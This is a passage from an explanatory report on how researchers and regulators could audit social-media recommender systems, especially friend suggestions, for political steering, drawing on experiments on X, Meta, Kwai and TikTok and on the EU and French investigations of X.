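Dividing views by followers also creates a problem, because views do not usually grow in proportion to followers. In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) found that views of videos about Trump grew roughly as followers to the power of 0.73. An account with ten times as many followers would get about 5.4 times as many views, so its views per follower would be 46 percent lower, which an auditor could mistake for suppression.

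Ibrahim and Girmay tested whether TikTok gave less reach to one side of three political disputes. In April 2026, they recorded hourly view counts for 2,753 videos from 67 accounts, which produced 556,946 observations. When they treated every hourly observation as independent, the gap between pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian accounts had a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴⁶. When they reduced each account to a single value, the p-value was 0.81.

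A video has nearly the same number of views at noon as at one o'clock, so the second observation adds almost no information. Videos from the same account also resemble each other, and the Israel-Palestine comparison included only 25 accounts. To demonstrate the problem, Ibrahim and Girmay assigned accounts to the two sides at random, which removed any real effect of political stance. The hourly analysis still produced a significant difference 95 percent of the time, while the account-level analysis did so about 4 percent of the time, close to the expected 5 percent.

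The two sides also differed in other ways that can each affect views per follower. The median pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the median pro-Israel one, and most pro-Palestinian videos were in Arabic. Researchers usually first recorded pro-Palestinian videos within an hour of posting, but pro-Israel ones more than five days after posting.

With so few accounts, the account-level test could rule out only large gaps, so its result does not prove that TikTok treated both sides equally. The data are compatible with a gap in which a randomly chosen account from one side outperforms one from the other 70 percent of the time.

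Even a real gap in exposure between political groups may have a cause other than political bias. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) found that right-leaning accounts on Twitter, before it became X, posted more agitating content and were closer to Elon Musk in the network, and that both were associated with greater exposure. Twitter's code contained labels identifying users as Democrats or Republicans, but the company probably used them for testing and monitoring. An auditor who compared the two parties without considering the style of their posts could therefore conclude that the algorithm or users favored one party when they favored provocative posts.

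### The data an auditor would need

None of these studies measured whether users' opinions changed. To show that a new recommender affected opinions, an auditor would have to combine several kinds of records.

| Records | What they are for | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Dated suggestions, including those users ignored | Separating what the platform offered from what users chose | Tumblr's internal logs, used by Aiello and Barbieri |
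| Dated links, including those users later deleted | Finding which suggestions changed the network, and for how long | Bluesky's public records, used by Balduf and colleagues |
| Repeated measures of the same users' opinions | Detecting a change in the opinion distribution | None in these studies |
| The same measures for people the change did not affect | Removing the influence of news and other events | The non-news pages in Talaga and colleagues' study, though only for reactions |

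Suppose a platform introduces a new friend recommender in one country but not in its neighbour. Over the next year, the average opinion on a tax rises from 0.50 to 0.56 in the first country and from 0.49 to 0.53 in the second. The recommender's estimated effect is 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02. This assumes that opinion would have risen by the same amount in both countries without the new recommender, which the auditor can partly check by comparing their trends in earlier years. Friendships across the border would spread some of the effect to the second country and make the estimate too small.

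Opinions would also be harder to analyze than links. Users can accept a suggestion on the day a recommender launches, so new links jump at once and the effect appears in β₂. A new friend's influence would probably build up over months, so its effect would appear mainly in β₃, the change in slope. Many other things can change the slope of public opinion over several months, so the exact launch date is much less useful and the comparison group matters more.

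The effect may also be small. If the standard deviation of individual opinion changes over the year is 0.25, an auditor would need about 39,200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average effect of 0.005 at the 5 percent level. This assumes that people's opinions change independently, which is unlikely among friends or within one country, so the real number would be higher.

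The opinion questions would have to stay the same throughout. Malik and Pfeffer also studied film ratings on Netflix, which jumped in March 2004 by about 0.12 on a scale from 1 to 5. An earlier researcher had suspected that Netflix changed the words beside each rating, though nobody outside the company confirmed it. If a platform measured political opinions with its own polls, a similar change in wording could make it look as if users' opinions had shifted.

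Even after estimating an effect on opinions, the auditor would have to compare the timestamped suggestions with those of a relevance-only recommender to tell whether there was targeting.

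## Randomized experiments on real users

In a randomized experiment, researchers randomly assign users to different versions of a platform. News and differences between people then affect all groups about equally, so researchers can attribute a clear difference in opinion between the groups to the platform. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on whether friend suggestions change political opinions. The closest is a test of X's feed, which changed whom people followed as well as what they read.

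### Turning X's ranked feed on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited active US users of X through the polling firm YouGov in the summer of 2023. X offered two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered those posts, hid some and added others from accounts the user didn't follow. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one feed and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed surveys at both the start and the end.

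X was not involved, so the researchers had to collect their own records. After the final survey, they obtained lists of the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. At the start, 784 participants also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed, and 599 did so at the end. About 85 percent of all participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

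Before the experiment, 76 percent of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest used the chronological one, so the experiment tested turning the algorithm both on and off. The table gives the results at the end of the experiment, in percent. The first column is an average score for prioritizing issues important to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime.

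| Feed before and during the experiment | Republican priorities | Consider investigations of Trump unacceptable | Lack a positive view of Ukraine's president | Follow any conservative account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological throughout | 37.8 | 19.6 | 33.4 | 8.0 |
| Chronological, then algorithmic | 42.5 | 25.2 | 40.9 | 11.7 |
| Algorithmic throughout | 43.3 | 23.4 | 41.0 | 9.8 |
| Algorithmic, then chronological | 44.3 | 22.4 | 40.2 | 10.0 |

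Turning the algorithm on raised agreement with Republican priorities by 4.7 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). An index of all the questions about policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Partisanship and affective polarization, which compares people's feelings about the two parties, did not change. An auditor who asked only about party loyalty would have missed the effect.

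Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes or on the kinds of accounts people followed. If turning it off had undone the effect of turning it on, the index would have fallen by about 0.12, but it rose by 0.02. That difference of 0.14 is nearly three times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. This comparison is needed because one significant result and one insignificant result do not prove that two effects differ.

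The change seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, although Gauthier and colleagues say the sample is too small to test this reliably. If the change did come mainly from those groups, the algorithm probably increased the spread of opinions on these issues as well as moving the average.

This is good evidence that a content feed affected opinions, but it is not evidence of targeting or intent. Conservative posts made up 14.6 percent of the chronological feed and 17.1 percent of the algorithmic one, while the share of liberal posts rose only from 32.0 to 33.0 percent. The algorithmic feed also favoured popular posts. Its posts averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. A system that selected posts only for engagement might have favoured conservative posts too. To test for targeting, the experiment would have needed an engagement-only feed for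 comparison.

### How new links could make the effect last

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm has a lasting effect because it changes whom people follow. A user sees a post from an unfamiliar account, follows the account and continues to see its posts after returning to the chronological feed. Among participants who began on the chronological feed, 11.7 percent of those who switched to the algorithm were following a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0 percent of those who did not switch.

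The paper describes these two figures that way, but they may instead be the average share of conservative accounts among all the accounts each person followed. The paper gives a margin of error of about 3 points for the difference, while a yes-or-no measure would have a margin of about 5 points in a group of 556 people. Either way, the algorithm moved people's follows in a conservative direction.

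Data from the browser extension provide more direct support. A chronological feed contains only posts from followed accounts, so it changes when people follow different accounts. At the end of the experiment, the researchers compared the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm with those of people who had not. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points (60 percent) higher for those who had switched. The two groups' feeds had not differed in this way at the start.

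This comparison uses small samples. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and if they resembled the other participants, about 145 of them had started on the chronological feed. The confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points, so the true change could be modest or very large.

Gauthier and colleagues randomized the feed but not which accounts participants followed, so they cannot show that the new follows changed anyone's opinions. Participants may have changed their minds after reading strangers' posts, then followed accounts they had come to agree with.

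No one in the experiment turned the algorithm on and later turned it off. Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) reports that the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from people who were already using the algorithm when the experiment began and whose opinions did not change when they left it. To test persistence directly, researchers would have to switch the people who turned the algorithm on back to a chronological feed and survey them again.

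Differences between the two starting groups could also explain why turning the algorithm on had an effect but turning it off did not. Users of the chronological feed had opted into it, and they were older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. The results held when the researchers reweighted each group to resemble the other. But they acknowledge that differences they did not measure, such as in desire for control, may have made the groups react differently to the same posts.

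If this explanation is right, it matters for friend recommendations, because accepting one also creates a link that can last for years. The size of the effect may be different, though. On X's feed, people read a post before deciding whether to follow its author, so they probably chose authors they found persuasive. A friend suggestion may show little more than a name, a photo and some mutual friends.

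### Why Meta's experiment found no effect

An earlier and much larger experiment found no effect on political attitudes. Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to study about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users from October to December 2020 (Princeton SPIA, *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election*, 2023). They gave some users a chronological feed and left the others on the usual algorithms.

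The chronological feed substantially reduced the time people spent on both platforms. It also showed them more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, more posts from moderate friends. Even so, their views on issues, feelings about the parties and political knowledge did not change significantly.

Gauthier and colleagues point out that Meta's experiment only turned the algorithm off, which had no effect on attitudes in their own experiment either. Facebook and Instagram users may already have followed accounts that the algorithms had shown them. If so, the chronological feed would have kept showing them those accounts, and Meta's experiment could not have detected any earlier influence from the algorithms.

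The choice of questions may explain part of the difference. Feelings about the parties tend to be stable, and neither experiment changed them. On X, the clearest effects were on opinions about topics then in the news, such as the investigations of Trump. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Meta's experiment also included questions about political issues. The platforms, their owners and the political events of 2020 and 2023 differed too, and comparing two experiments cannot separate all these causes.

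Both experiments also missed effects that reach everyone. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that ranking algorithms can change what people choose to post. If an algorithm promotes angry posts and politicians learn to write them, people with a chronological feed will read angrier posts too. The two groups might then have similar opinions even though the algorithm had affected both. Munger argues in the newsletter *Never Met a Science* that even an experiment of this size could not manipulate a platform's history or its effects on the people who create content.

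*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment from the same project that is more relevant to friend suggestions. During the 2020 election, researchers reduced 23,377 users' exposure to like-minded sources by about a third. The change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including affective polarization and ideological extremity. This weakens the claim that like-minded contacts quickly make people more extreme. But the researchers changed only how much users saw from these sources, and only for a limited period, when many of the links had probably existed for years.

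### Experiments on friend suggestions

Experiments on friend suggestions have mostly measured links and activity. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *People You May Know*, report a large randomized experiment on the video platform Kwai. Friend recommendations gave users larger and denser networks, with more mutual friendships and more varied contacts. These effects grew over time, and users also posted, read and interacted more. The researchers do not report effects on opinions, so it is unclear whether the more varied contacts also had more varied politics.

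Young people, men and city dwellers responded more strongly to Kwai's recommendations. If these groups leaned towards one side of an issue, that side could gain more new links without any targeting.

Sun and Taylor (2019), in *Displaying Things in Common to Encourage Friendship Formation*, ran an experiment on a large social network that they do not name, although Taylor was at Facebook. Users browsed profile cards of people they might befriend. For more than 50 million pairs of users, the researchers randomly varied whether the card mentioned any hometown, city, school, workplace or interest the two shared.

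Among pairs with no mutual friends, mentioning one shared trait made a friendship 7.3 percent more likely, and mentioning two made it 10.3 percent more likely. Unusual traits, such as a hometown few users shared, had a larger effect. Fewer than one pair in 1,000 became friends, so a 10 percent increase adds only roughly one friendship per 10,000 pairs. Sun and Taylor measured friend requests, friendships and later interactions such as likes and comments, but not opinions.

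Their result shows that a platform could steer users in a way that an audit of its suggestions could miss. Suppose a platform suggests equal numbers of supporters and opponents of a new tax, but mentions a shared hometown only beside the supporters. The list would look balanced, but users would probably befriend more supporters. An auditor should therefore record both whom the platform suggests and how it presents each person.

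Zhang and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that measured other effects of friend suggestions. On LinkedIn, suggesting more distant contacts helped people pass on more job opportunities, so changing the suggestions can have effects outside the network. On an internal network at IBM, users accepted friends of friends more often than other suggestions, but interacted least with the friends they gained this way. A recommender that produces many new friendships may therefore have little influence on opinions if the new friends rarely interact.

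Outsiders have trouble creating enough links to run such an experiment themselves. In *Follow Nudges without Budges*, Kurek, Budak and colleagues (2025) bought advertisements on X that asked followers of accounts known for health misinformation to follow a reliable health source instead, either a US government health agency or a group of scientists called Those Nerdy Girls. X showed the advertisements 28,582 times, and users clicked about 1 percent of the time.

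X restricted access to its data during the study, so the researchers could count new followers only for the scientists, who shared their follower list. The agency declined to share its own. The scientists gained three followers from about 14,500 showings. Each new follower cost more than $100, so giving 10,000 people one new link this way would cost over $1 million. Users might accept a platform's own suggestions much more readily, but only the platform can randomize those for everyone.

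### Why comparing individual users can miss a shift

Even when a platform randomizes its suggestions, comparing users who receive them with users who do not can give the wrong answer. In the ring of five users, linking users 1 and 3 brings all five to 0.558 instead of 0.50 under DeGroot's rule. Comparing the final opinions of users 1 and 3 with those of the other three would show no difference, even though the link changed all five.

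This is an extreme case of spillover, in which recommendations affect people who did not receive them. Friend suggestions are especially prone to it because every friendship involves two people. If Ana receives suggestions and Ben does not, Ben still gains a friend when he accepts Ana's request. Each of them may then influence other people, including some whose suggestions did not change.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose receiving recommendations raises a user's opinion by 0.01, and having friends who receive them raises it by up to a further 0.03, in proportion to the share of friends who do. If everyone receives recommendations, the average opinion rises by

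0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04

If the platform instead gives recommendations to a random half of its users, about half of everyone's friends receive them. Recipients' opinions rise by 0.025 (0.01 directly and 0.015 through their friends), while everyone else's rise by 0.015 through their friends. The difference between the two groups is 0.01, so the experiment misses three quarters of the effect.

Spillover can also make an effect look too large. When Zhang and colleagues simulated such tests and corrected for spillover, the estimates still overstated how much suggesting similar people increased homophily, and understated how much suggesting friends of friends reduced it. In most cases, the estimates became less accurate as the network grew. A platform therefore cannot assume that the true effect is at least as large as its usual tests show.

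### Randomizing whole clusters

One remedy is to divide the network into clusters of closely connected users and assign each whole cluster to one version of the recommender, so that most of a user's friends receive the same version as the user. Suppose in the last example 80 percent of each user's friends are in the same cluster and the others are spread evenly across the network. In clusters that receive recommendations, 90 percent of a user's friends receive them too, and opinions rise by 0.037. In the other clusters, only 10 percent of a user's friends receive them, and opinions rise by 0.003. The difference is 0.034, much closer to the true effect of 0.04.

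*Graph cluster randomization* (2013) develops this approach for large social networks. It defines when a user's surroundings are close enough to what they would be if everyone received the new version, and calculates each user's chance of meeting that condition. If the platform assigned users one by one with even odds, a person and all ten of their friends would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of receiving the new version. If those 11 people belonged to only two clusters, the chance would be 1 in 4. Clustering therefore gives researchers far more people whose experience resembles a full launch.

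Finding good clusters is difficult because ordinary methods can produce some that are enormous. Min, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*, describe a solution that Kuaishou, the company behind Kwai, uses on its network of hundreds of millions of users. They combine follows, comments, likes, shares and messages into one measure of how strongly two users are connected. The algorithm then considers moving each user to a neighbouring cluster and gives the move a score:

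score = connections to the cluster − connections expected by chance − size penalty

Clusters up to a chosen size τ have no penalty. For larger clusters, the penalty is α × k × (size − τ) / τ, where k is the average user's total connection strength and α sets how much balance in cluster size matters. If k is 100, α is 0.3 and τ is 5,000, a cluster of 7,500 people has a penalty of 15. A user joins it only if they have over 15 more connections to it than expected by chance and no other cluster has a higher score. The algorithm later splits any cluster that is still above the maximum size. In a test of a content-sharing feature, Min and colleagues found much less spillover than with individual assignment.

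Clusters have a cost, because people in the same cluster resemble each other and provide less independent information. If researchers survey m people in each cluster and their opinion changes have a correlation of ρ, the number of people they need grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

An experiment that randomizes clusters of 50 people, with a correlation of 0.02 within clusters, needs almost twice as many people as one that randomizes individuals. Kuaishou recovers some of the lost precision by predicting each user's behaviour from earlier data and removing the predictable part from the comparison. Researchers studying opinions could do the same by surveying users before the experiment.

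Clusters can also create a new bias. *Minimizing Interference and Selection Bias in Network Experiment Design* (Fatemi and Zheleva, 2020) shows that the two groups may contain different kinds of users. This is a particular danger in political research because friends tend to agree. If a few large left-wing clusters happened to receive the new recommender, the two groups would have different opinions from the start. Fatemi and Zheleva propose matching similar clusters. For an experiment on opinions, researchers could pair clusters with similar politics and assign one from each pair to each version.

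### An experiment on friend recommendations and opinions

No existing experiment combines all these elements, but a platform could run one that does. The platform would randomly assign matched clusters to one of three conditions: no friend suggestions, suggestions chosen only for relevance, or its current system. Comparing the current system with no suggestions would measure its overall effect on opinions. Comparing it with the relevance-only version would show whether the parts of the system that go beyond relevance change opinions. A difference there would identify those parts as the ones to investigate, though it would not prove targeting.

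The actual system and the relevance-only version may differ only slightly in their effect on opinions. In the earlier invented example, the average opinion was 0.57 with the actual system and 0.56 with the relevance-only ranker. If individual opinion changes have a standard deviation of 0.25, detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 9,800 independent people per condition. With 50 people per cluster and a within-cluster correlation of 0.02, it takes about 19,400 people per condition, in nearly 390 clusters. A large platform could run an experiment of this size, but it would be far larger than the X experiment.

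In some clusters, the researchers should show suggestions to only half the members. They could then measure the spillover directly by comparing the other half with people in clusters where nobody gets suggestions. If the invented effects above were correct and no friendships crossed between clusters, the opinions of non-recipients in the half-treated clusters would rise by 0.015.

The platform would also have to keep the feed's rules the same in every condition. Otherwise the feed might replace a missing friend's posts with similar posts from strangers, which would hide the effect of the friendship. The platform could test each version of the recommender with both a chronological and an algorithmic feed, to find out whether new links and feed ranking strengthen each other's effects. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* did not test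 the two together.

The experiment should include many newcomers, because long-time users would keep the friends they had already found through suggestions. Before showing newcomers any suggestions, the platform could assign them to clusters based on the contacts they upload or who invited them.

Researchers could survey users before the experiment, after six months and after a year, which would give new friends time to influence them. The surveys should cover current issues as well as party loyalty, and the researchers should report the spread and shape of the distribution of opinions along with the average. The researchers should also choose one main outcome in advance. Afterwards, the platform could give everyone the same recommender and repeat the survey to find out whether the differences between the groups last.

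Consent would be harder to obtain than in the X experiment, where participants agreed to use a setting that was available to everyone. A cluster experiment changes the friend suggestions shown to many people who never answer a survey, and the friendships it creates may outlast it. The platform could reduce the risk by testing only recommenders it would be willing to use anyway and excluding any designed to change opinions.

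Researchers without a platform's help could run a smaller version in the European Union, where X lets users turn off personalized account suggestions. They could pay volunteers and randomly assign each one a setting, as Gauthier and colleagues did with the feed. This would measure how personalized suggestions affect the volunteers, but not how those effects spread to their friends.

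## Official audits, data access and investigations

Only a platform can run the full experiment on friend suggestions, but regulators, prosecutors and courts can demand records the company already holds. These include logs of its suggestions, what its ranking model is designed to optimize, the results of its own tests and staff messages about them. The European Union and France have both used such powers against X.

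### Which records would support which claim

| Record | Claim it could support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of suggestions, including candidates the system scored but did not show | Targeting | Whether opinions changed |
| Ranking goals, training data and model weights | Targeting, and intent if the goal rewards a change in opinion | Whether opinions changed |
| Records of experiments | Effect, if the company measured opinions | Whether the company acted on the results |
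| Internal messages and decision papers | Intent | Whether the plan worked |

Experiment records and decision papers matter most when the friend suggestions look ordinary. If a company chose among several equally accurate recommenders, a paper explaining the choice could show whether the company preferred one for its political effect or for keeping users active.

Internal documents often show what a company knew rather than what it intended. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that, according to a 2016 Facebook presentation, the company's recommendation tools accounted for 64 percent of all joins to extremist groups. This is evidence that the tools changed which groups people joined and that some staff knew it, but not that anyone wanted those groups to grow. The figure also does not measure users' opinions.

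The newsletter Platformer reported in February 2023 that Twitter engineers had boosted Elon Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000 after one of them drew fewer views than a post by President Biden. Musk said reports of an unusual boost were incorrect. If Platformer was right, someone intended to give Musk a larger audience, but an investigator would need further evidence that the aim was to change political opinions.

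### Duties under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The text published by the Council of the EU defines a recommender system as an automated system that a platform uses to suggest "specific information" to users or prioritise it.

The Digital Services Act's definition of a recommender system does not mention friends or accounts, but a suggested profile almost certainly counts as the "specific information" it covers. The Act requires very large platforms to offer an option without profiling for each of their recommender systems, and X seems to include account suggestions among these, since it offers EU users a version without personalization. Even if a court read the definition more narrowly, these platforms would still have to assess the risks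 of friend suggestions, because that duty covers all of a service's algorithmic systems.

Platforms must also state the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, including the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. They do not have to publish numerical weights, so a company could disclose that it uses mutual friends and predicted engagement without revealing enough for anyone to reproduce its suggestions.

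Very large platforms must assess the risks their services create at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact. These risks include negative effects on civic discourse and elections, and the company must consider how its recommender systems contribute to them. It must then take reasonable measures against the risks and keep the supporting documents for at least three years. The weakness is that the company writes the assessment itself, and would have little reason to disclose deliberate steering if it were doing it.

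Independent auditors check compliance every year at the company's expense. The company must give them all relevant data and access to its premises. An auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, audited it for more than ten years in a row, or agreed to a fee that depends on the result. The auditor then gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

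A positive opinion means that the company met its duties, not that the auditor found no steering. An auditor could compare the real recommender with a relevance-only version, but the Act's article on audits doesn't require that test.

### What researchers can obtain

The Act gives researchers two ways to get data. One lets researchers who are independent of commercial interests and meet certain security conditions use the platform's publicly accessible data. This might include posts and public follow lists, but not friend suggestions, which the platform shows to one user at a time.

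Researchers who want logs of suggestions need the second route, which is open only to "vetted" researchers. They must belong to a research organisation, disclose their funding, protect the data and show that they need it to study systemic risks in the EU. The national regulator in the country where the platform is based decides whether they qualify and sends the request to the company. For X, Meta and TikTok, that country is Ireland.

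The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it lacks the data or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator has another 15 days to decide.

Vetted access became usable in October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. The rules give examples of data that researchers can request, including users' relationship networks, data used to personalise recommendations and the results of tests on new features. These are close to what an audit of friend suggestions would need. But as of December 2026, no study appears to have used vetted access to analyse a platform's internal logs of friend suggestions.

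Researchers have struggled to get even public data. In October 2025, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had failed to give them adequate access, according to the American Society of International Law. The Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) contains a final finding against X that covers researchers' access to public data.

X then promised to process applications faster, provide public data for free and stop using its terms to prohibit eligible researchers from collecting it automatically. The EU's advisory board of national regulators judged the overall plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. The Commission accepted it anyway after clarifying several points (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan, and an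 outside audit will follow.

### The Commission's case against X

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, the first under the Digital Services Act. SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act* lists the duties X was suspected of breaching, including those on risk assessment, deceptive design, advertising records and public data.

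Political steering became a prominent issue in the case in January 2025, when Musk was publicly supporting the AfD before Germany's election. Agence Europe's *After Elon Musk's actions, Commission announces it is stepping up its investigation* reported a suspicion that X had manipulated its algorithms to shape public debate in Europe. About fifty members of the European Parliament had asked the Commission how it would enforce the Act. Armangau (2025) reported in *European Commission seeks more information from X on algorithms* that the Commission was examining recent changes to the algorithm and the prominence of certain accounts.

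On January 17, the Commission asked X for internal documents about its recommender and any recent changes to it. It also ordered the company to preserve documents about future changes until the end of 2025, and requested access to technical interfaces that would help it study content moderation and how widely accounts spread (EU Reporter, *Commission addresses additional investigatory measures to X in the ongoing proceedings*).

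The preservation order came too late to protect records of any change in July 2024, when Musk endorsed Trump and the reach of his posts rose. The Commission has to rely on whatever records X had kept from that period.

The Commission has stronger powers if it doubts a company's answers. Its officials can inspect offices, copy records in any form, question staff and demand explanations of algorithms. If the company resists, national authorities must help, with police if necessary. The Commission can also order access to databases and bring in outside experts. It can fine a company up to 1 percent of its annual turnover for supplying misleading information.

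In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency and design rules, but did not settle whether X's recommender had favoured a political side. In January 2026, it widened the recommender part of the case (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) reports that the extension covers X's switch to a recommender based on Grok, the AI model from Musk's company xAI.

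As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published any finding on political steering. It may have unpublished evidence, since Virkkunen (2025) told the European Parliament in *Parliamentary question* that findings in open investigations remain confidential.

X does not appear to have published its answers about the recommender. In the wider dispute, Musk said in 2024 that the Commission had offered X a secret deal to avoid a fine if it quietly censored speech. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible at the time, denied this and pointed out that the Act lets any very large platform offer commitments to settle a case, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission finds X in breach of the DSA*.

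A settlement could end a European Commission case without establishing whether the network steered its users' opinions, because the Commission can make a company's commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. A fine would not prove intent, because the Commission can also fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover for negligence, such as failing to assess how its recommender might affect an election.

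The Commission is also investigating TikTok's handling of election risks. It opened the case in December 2024, after Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election. The main concern was that outsiders had exploited TikTok's recommender, not that the company had steered users itself. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* lists the case as still open in early 2026. In November 2026, the Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok's main feed over its "rabbit hole effect", not political bias (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

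### The French criminal investigation

Morales (2026) reports in *Justicia francesa cita a declarar a Musk y allana sede de X* that French prosecutors began investigating X in early 2025 after members of parliament complained that its algorithms were biased. In July 2025, X said it had refused the authorities' request for its recommendation algorithm and real-time data on all posts. It also accused the experts chosen to analyse the data of being hostile to X. Musk called the case a "politically motivated criminal investigation".

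French police and Europol searched X's Paris office on February 3, 2026. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026), citing Deutsche Welle, lists boosting far-right extremist content among the alleged offences. The investigation also covers sexualized deepfakes made with Grok and suspected complicity in distributing child sexual abuse material, so the search doesn't show that prosecutors had found evidence of political steering.

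Musk did not appear for questioning on April 20. On May 7, the prosecutor's office announced it had passed the case to investigating judges. It asked them to place Musk, former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies, including X Corp and xAI, under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Under French law, a formal investigation comes before any trial and is not a finding of guilt.

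The judges had apparently not taken that step against Musk by late August. Noude (2026) reported then in *Elon Musk* that Johanna Brousse, head of the Paris prosecutor's cybercrime section, was calling for it in a forthcoming book. No court appears to have ruled on the allegations about the algorithm.

French criminal law generally requires intent, so this case may depend more on internal messages than the Commission's does. One offence prosecutors named in 2025 was tampering with the operation of a data-processing system. To prove it, they might only need to show that someone deliberately altered X's ranking, not that the person wanted to change opinions.

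The public allegations in the French and Commission cases concern posts and the prominence of accounts. Neither case is known to include friend suggestions, although documents about X's recommenders could cover them.

### What published code can prove

Twitter published much of its recommendation code in March 2023, including the service behind "Who to Follow". The accompanying documentation explains that the service ranks accounts by a weighted sum of two probabilities:

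score = a × P(follow if suggested) + b × P(positive engagement if followed)

Here a and b set the importance of each part. Nothing in the formula refers to politics, but the probabilities come from trained models, and Twitter said it was not releasing the model weights or training data.

Retraining the model can change who ranks first even when the published code stays the same. In an invented example, a and b are both 1, and the model gives an opponent of a new tax probabilities of 0.11 and 0.30, and a supporter 0.10 and 0.30. The opponent ranks first, with 0.41 against 0.40. If the company retrains the model on data that over-represents successful suggestions of supporters, the supporter's first probability might rise to 0.12. The supporter would then rank first, with 0.42 against 0.41.

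X's next major code release, in January 2026, covered the "For You" feed, which selects posts, but as first published it did not include the account-suggestion service. The new system also replaces hand-written rules with a model that learns from users' behaviour, so there is even less to check by reading the code.

Published code can still expose an explicit rule, such as extra points for accounts from one party. Finding no such rule proves little, because a preference could be in the model weights, the training data or a component the company didn't publish. Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the code it publishes. An inspector with access to X's servers could compare the running code with the published version, and a cryptographic commitment like the one Waiwitlikhit and colleagues propose could tie later answers to one version of the model.

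### Objections to compulsory access

Giving researchers records of friend suggestions raises serious privacy concerns because the records reveal relationships and are hard to anonymize. A log might show that a user has uploaded a therapist's phone number, or that two people who are not friends share several contacts. University researchers won't necessarily use the data carefully. The Cambridge Analytica scandal began with one who collected data about Facebook users and their friends.

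To reduce the privacy risk, the Act requires vetted researchers to show that their request is proportionate and that they can keep the data secure. Researchers can also work inside the company's systems and take out only totals, but those who need to check individual suggestions would still see sensitive data.

Companies also worry that rivals could copy their systems and that spammers could learn to exploit them. Under the Act, a company can propose changes to a data request to protect its trade secrets, but the regulator decides whether to accept them. The public version of an audit can leave out confidential information, which protects the company but may prevent readers from checking the auditor's conclusion.

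Political pressure is harder to guard against. A government that can demand a platform's algorithm might use an investigation to push the company towards its own views. The concern is plausible because politicians have commented on these disputes while cases were open. In October 2026, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, accused Musk of orchestrating online harassment campaigns against European leaders and warned of interference in France's 2027 election, according to AFP's *France accuses Musk of online harassment, warns of election meddling* (2026). His accusation was not a result of the criminal investigation.

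Supporters of compulsory access can reply that investigating judges, not ministers, now run the French case, and that companies can challenge the Commission's decisions before the EU's Court of Justice. But the Commission is a political body that both investigates platforms and decides whether to fine them. It could reduce suspicion by choosing its test and threshold before seeing the data and applying them equally to a slant in either direction.

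### Access in the United States

US law has no general equivalent of the EU rules that give vetted researchers access to platform data. Congress has considered bills to create such access, including the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, but has not passed any. Researchers therefore depend mostly on company cooperation, volunteers and leaks.

The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer detailed questions about their practices, as it did with nine social media and video companies in 2020. Courts can make a company hand over internal messages in a lawsuit, and congressional committees can issue subpoenas. The House Judiciary Committee has used subpoenas to examine European pressure on American platforms, and in January 2026 it published the European Commission's decision against X, which the European Commission had marked as sensitive.

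In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court's majority treated a platform's selection and ordering of posts as expression protected by the First Amendment. It did not decide whether that protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A company that openly favoured one side in its friend suggestions might have a strong First Amendment defence. If a company had told users that it ranked accounts only by relevance, regulators could investigate whether it had deceived them, and its internal records could help show whether the claim was true.
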